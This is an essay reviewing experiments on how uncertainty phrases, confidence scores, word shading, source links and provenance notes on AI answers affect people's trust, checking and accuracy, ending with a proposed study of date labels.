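Most mariners in the 2011 questionnaire ignored the quality layer on electronic charts, and nobody tested whether those who used it steered differently. Researchers can run that test for AI answers by showing labels to only some people and comparing what the two groups do. So far, labels have clearly changed people's trust and habits, but they have rarely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

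### What counts as success

A label succeeds if people follow right answers more often and wrong ones less often, or if they spend their checking on the claims that need it. A general fall in trust is not success, because people then reject right answers along with wrong ones. For yes-or-no questions, the arithmetic is simple:

accuracy = r × f + (1 − r) × (1 − g)

Here r is the share of the AI's answers that are right, f is the share of right answers that people follow, and g is the share of wrong answers that they follow. If half the answers are right, and people follow 80% of the right ones and 50% of the wrong ones, their accuracy is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. A warning that lowers both f and g by 10 points leaves their accuracy at 65%. But if the AI is right 90% of the time, the same warning lowers their accuracy from 77% to 69%.

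Researchers usually choose questions that the AI gets wrong about half the time, so making people warier does no harm in these experiments. With a model that is nearly always right, the same wariness would do harm by leading people to doubt correct answers.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

People respond to how sure an answer sounds. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how the words introducing an answer to a trivia question affected how often people relied on it.

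| Opening words | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| While there is some uncertainty, I would guess | 16% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm completely sure it's | 92% |

The large differences are convincing, but the small ones may not be, because every figure is a multiple of 4%, which would fit about 25 judgements per phrase. People also saw the phrases without real AI answers, so the test measured how they interpret the words but not whether the words help them.

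Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested conditions closer to ordinary use. They gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. One group worked without AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. The first of these three groups saw answers that never expressed doubt. For the second, half the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with an impersonal phrase such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems".

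People who saw doubt expressed in the first person were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right than people who saw no doubt. Impersonal wording had weaker effects in the same direction, but none were statistically significant, so impersonal wording may still help.

The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so "I'm not sure" was as likely to introduce a right answer as a wrong one, yet it raised accuracy. Half the answers were wrong, so by the formula above, accuracy would not have changed if agreement with right and wrong answers had fallen equally. Agreement with wrong answers must have fallen more, and an exploratory analysis by Kim and colleagues supports this, although people still followed some wrong answers. The most likely explanation is that the doubt made people look elsewhere or think again, which exposed some of the errors. If so,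 the phrase worked as a reminder to check, and its value depended on how many errors there were to find.

### Matching the words to the model's confidence

A better label would express doubt only where there is reason for it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, studied how much this would help people. Their 301 participants read a question and a model's answer with an explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers also calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, but didn't show it to participants.

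With ordinary explanations, people mostly overestimated the models' accuracy and could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, while the models' own confidence reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models' confidence therefore contained information about their errors that the explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, the explanations varied in wording ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure") and in length. People's estimates followed the wording closely. They also rose with length, although the longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.54, compared with 0.57 for a bare statement of the answer and how sure the model was). For GPT-3.5, a typical long explanation had 115 words and a bare statement about nine. Long explanations may therefore lead people to trust a model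 more than they should.

The researchers then simulated a system that matches its wording to its confidence. They set two cutoffs on the model's confidence and kept only the judgements in which the wording fit. With cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.7, for example, they kept a judgement of an answer with a confidence of 0.3 only if the participant had read "I am not sure". In the judgements they kept, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But nobody used a system whose wording always matched its confidence, so the simulation can't show whether people would learn to rely on the wording or stop noticing it.

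People's own answers did not improve either. On the multiple-choice questions, participants could choose a different answer from the model's, but they kept the model's 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Steyvers and colleagues attribute this to participants not knowing enough to do better. Whether to reject a doubtful answer also depends on the number of options. Suppose a model's answer to a four-option question has a 40% chance of being right. If the other three options are equally likely, each has only a 20% chance, so someone who fully understands the warning should still follow the model. On a yes-or-no question, the opposite answer would have a 60% chance, so they should choose that instead. Anyone who can look up the answer has a better option in both cases, but this experiment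 did not include that step.

### Scores on answers, steps and words

Numbers and colours can be more specific than phrases because they can mark which part of an answer is doubtful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared three ways of doing this. They recruited 275 Americans, nearly all with a university degree and none in medical work, and kept the 192 who passed their screening and attention checks, 48 in each group. Everyone answered the same eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of the same prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. They could also open the links in each answer or search Google in a panel beside it.

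One group saw only the answers. The others also saw one of these labels:

- A single score for the whole answer, such as "Uncertainty: 87%", with a red bar. The researchers had asked the model for this number.
- A diagram that broke the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- Red shading behind individual words, darker for words to which the model had given a lower probability. Users could set a threshold that hid the lighter shading.

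| Label | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Accuracy | Confidence in own answers (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| One score for the answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Scores on reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the labels improved accuracy, and the differences between the four accuracy figures are small enough to be due to chance. Shading raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, but by about the same amount for right and wrong answers, so people became no better at judging when to follow it. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the shading reassured people. That is plausible, because when only a few words are red, most of the answer looks safe. In a yes-or-no answer, though, one wrong word at the start can make the whole answer wrong, and the explanation that follows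 can still be quite predictable. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called it visual noise.

Scores on reasoning steps, by contrast, barely changed how often people agreed with the AI, but people checked its answers less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a label, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They also reported relying on the AI more. The researchers conclude that the diagram replaced outside checking, and they consider this a risk.

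However, people who saw the diagram aimed their remaining searches better, searching on 34% of the questions the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. The group without labels showed no significant difference of this kind. The diagram may therefore have mostly prevented searches on answers that were already correct, which would be a success by the second test. But it did not improve accuracy or significantly reduce the time people took, so the benefit to the user is hard to see.

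These results call for some caution. The rise in agreement was only just statistically significant, and it was one of about ten outcomes the researchers tested. The labels also differed in more than their level of detail. The diagram added arguments to read, which alone could have made people less inclined to open a link. One participant gave that reason, writing that the tool already summarised all the key information. The researchers argue that these differences are realistic because each level of detail needs its own method and display, but they can't attribute the effects to detail alone.

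### Did the labels fail, or were the scores bad?

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that accuracy did not improve partly because models' statements of uncertainty are often overconfident, and an uninformative score can't help people even if they read it correctly. They did not adjust the scores to match the model's real accuracy because they wanted to test what current systems would show.

For the single score, the explanation doesn't fit well. These are the scores for seven of the eight questions:

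| AI's answer | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 87%, 75%, 55%, 42% |
| Right | 52%, 21%, 7% |

When each wrong answer is paired with each right one, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs, an AUROC of 0.92. The average uncertainty was 48% and the actual error rate was 57%, so the scores were somewhat overconfident. Someone who rejected every answer marked above 50% and accepted the rest would have judged five of the seven correctly, or 71%. The people who saw these scores got 62% on the full set. Seven questions are far too few to judge the method, but on these questions people did not fully use the information in the scores.

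The confident text above the score may have been one obstacle. When asked whether spironolactone is an approved acne drug in the United States, the model wrongly answered yes and explained what the approval reflected, in two paragraphs that expressed no doubt. The label below showed an uncertainty of 55%, with no explanation of what the number meant. If it meant the chance of an error, the reader should have chosen "no". Some participants complained that they couldn't tell how the system had arrived at the number. Kim and colleagues' phrases, by contrast, were part of the answer and needed no interpretation.

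Checking the answers was also hard. The researchers had picked questions that a quick search would not settle, such as whether American regulators approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before chronic rhinosinusitis, and some of the links in the answers were broken. One participant reported searching carefully and being very confident in the results, but got only half the questions right, no better than guessing. Even a perfect warning would not help a reader like this, because the search it prompted would fail.

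For the shaded words, however, poor scores may well be part of the explanation, because token probabilities reflect the choice of wording as well as the facts. Scores for single claims in long answers are also usually much weaker than 0.92, so a real product would probably give users less useful information than the single score did in this experiment.

### Source links, working and broken

Many AI search products show links to sources, and far more people see those than see any confidence score. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested both in a much larger experiment, with 4,927 participants chosen to represent American adults. Each participant saw results for nine searches on subjects such as gun control, inflation and adult vaccines. Everyone saw the same text, taken from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results. The text was randomly shown with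 links, coloured highlighting, another feature or nothing added.

Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each result was, and the average of the five ratings gave a trust score from 1 to 7. On average, links raised the score by 0.09 points and highlighting lowered it by 0.16. Both effects are small, but the sample was large enough to measure them well.

Some of the links were invented or broken, but they raised trust as much as the valid ones did. A link can therefore serve as a sign of quality even when it doesn't lead to a source. People shown links clicked more and spent longer on the results than people without them, but on average this extra attention did not make them trust the bad links less. The effect of links was stronger among people without a college degree.

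The highlighting used orange for passages where the model had low confidence and, in half of the cases, also used green for passages where it had high confidence. Trust fell in both versions, and further with orange alone. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence is high or low. Their design doesn't quite support that, because nobody saw green passages without orange ones. Highlighting also reduced clicks and reading time, which is worrying if labels are meant to make people check.

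The researchers measured trust, not whether participants ended up with true beliefs, so it is unknown whether any of this was good for them. Several of the searches also concerned policy disputes with no agreed answer. Whether a 0.16-point fall in trust is welcome depends on how accurate the summary was. The result on broken links is easier to judge, because an invented source should never make a claim more believable.

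Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, tested on a small scale whether people react differently when a system openly states that it has no source. They showed crowd workers two answers to the same question, one better than the other, and asked which they trusted more. They then added truthful notes to both answers and asked again. In one version of the test, the better answer came with a list of supporting passages, while the other, drawn from the model's stored knowledge, carried a note that it had no traceable origin. A second version linked each statement to its source, and a third pointed out topics that an answer had missed.

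Workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without the notes and in 165 with them. They switched from the worse answer to the better one in 69 cases, most often (27 times) when the notes linked individual statements to sources.

The result is less solid than these totals suggest. Only 21 workers took part, and six of them made 180 of the 300 comparisons. The same workers judged each pair twice in a row with only the notes changed, which must have made the purpose of the study fairly obvious. For two of the three kinds of note, the study was designed so that the better answer was the one with sources. An answer from stored knowledge can still be true, so the workers may have learned to prefer documented answers without getting better at spotting false ones.

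The workers' comments show where such notes have little effect. Some workers dismissed sources as irrelevant when the question was subjective. On practical questions, some preferred an answer with poorer support because it was clearer or gave more usable advice.

Even so, the note about untraceable origin is the closest thing in these experiments to the provenance label a chatbot could show when it answers without searching. A sentence stating that there is no source is harder to overlook than a missing link. Li and Aral found no difference in trust between good links and bad ones, but their participants had to discover for themselves that a link was bad.

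### Giving the reader something to do

With only a score, readers have to work out for themselves what is doubtful, why, and how to check it. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that marks specific details in a long answer, such as a date or the connection between two events, and ranks them by how likely they are to lack support. When the user selects one, a card explains what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching the web or asking another model.

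The researchers tested U-Lens with 18 participants aged 18 to 26. Each participant checked two AI-written texts before passing them to an imaginary teammate. They checked one text with U-Lens and the other with simple labels that rated the support for each sentence as low, medium or high. Both versions used the same scoring method, so the main difference was how the interface used the scores. Participants could check only five statements per text. For each, they could open a Wikipedia article, ask one of two models, postpone a decision or rely on their own knowledge.

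| | Sentence labels | U-Lens |
|---|---|---|
| Checks spent on statements without errors (of 5) | 1.75 | 0.13 |
| Correct judgements after checking | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Time for the whole task | 28.8 minutes | 22.3 minutes |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (0–5) | 2.75 | 3.59 |

The difference in correct judgements was not statistically significant, but the other three differences were. By the second test of success, this is the best result of any label here, because nearly every statement people checked was wrong. If people judged true and false statements equally well, they would have identified about 4.87 × 0.725 ≈ 3.5 errors per text with U-Lens and about 3.25 × 0.625 ≈ 2.0 with the sentence labels.

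People can also check a statement that contains an error and not recognise the error. With U-Lens, about 97% of the statements that people checked contained errors, but people reached the correct verdict less than three quarters of the time, even with a Wikipedia article at hand.

People took the system's main recommendation in only 43 of 90 checks, but ten of the 18 participants said it helped them phrase a question or know what to look for on a page. One realised that a sentence about a man's legal career contained several points to check: the city, the firm and whether there had been more than one firm. Thirteen said the system drew their attention to details, such as a birthplace, that they would have taken for granted.

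The marks also drew attention away from the rest of the text. Six participants worried that the marks broke up their reading or narrowed their view of the text. One admitted to not reading the unmarked parts very carefully, and another said they would never check an unmarked sentence. An error the system fails to mark is therefore more dangerous than the same error in an answer with no marks at all.

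The test also favoured the system because Mei and colleagues used texts from Qwen3-8B, a small model, and rejected any that were nearly free of errors. In an answer from a leading model, most flags would be false alarms, and many of the five checks would go to true statements with any interface. U-Lens combines finer marks, ranking, explanations and recommendations, so the experiment doesn't show which of them made the difference.

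### The missing experiment on age

These studies concern confidence and sources. None tested a label for the age of a claim or a warning about a model's knowledge cutoff. Most of their questions, such as whether fever is a common symptom of jock itch, had answers that were unlikely to change soon. The studies therefore offer little evidence on what people would do with a label such as "last supported in March 2024".

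People may respond differently to dates than to percentages, because an old date gives them a reason to look for something newer, while a percentage gives no hint of what to do next. But with a date, readers also have to judge whether its age matters for the claim. They should ignore March 2024 beside a footballer's date of birth and take it seriously beside the name of his coach. People who don't make that distinction would check either everything or nothing. A date might even make a claim look documented and so more believable, however old the date was, as the broken links did in Li and Aral's experiment.

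An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would show people AI answers that mix stale facts, old facts that are still true and recent facts. One group would see no label, one a general cutoff warning, one a date on each claim, and one a date with a button that searches for newer sources. A label would have worked if people looked up facts that can change, such as a team's coach, didn't bother to check fixed ones, such as a date of birth, and ended up with more correct answers. Counting how many people said they trusted the answer less would not be enough to show this.
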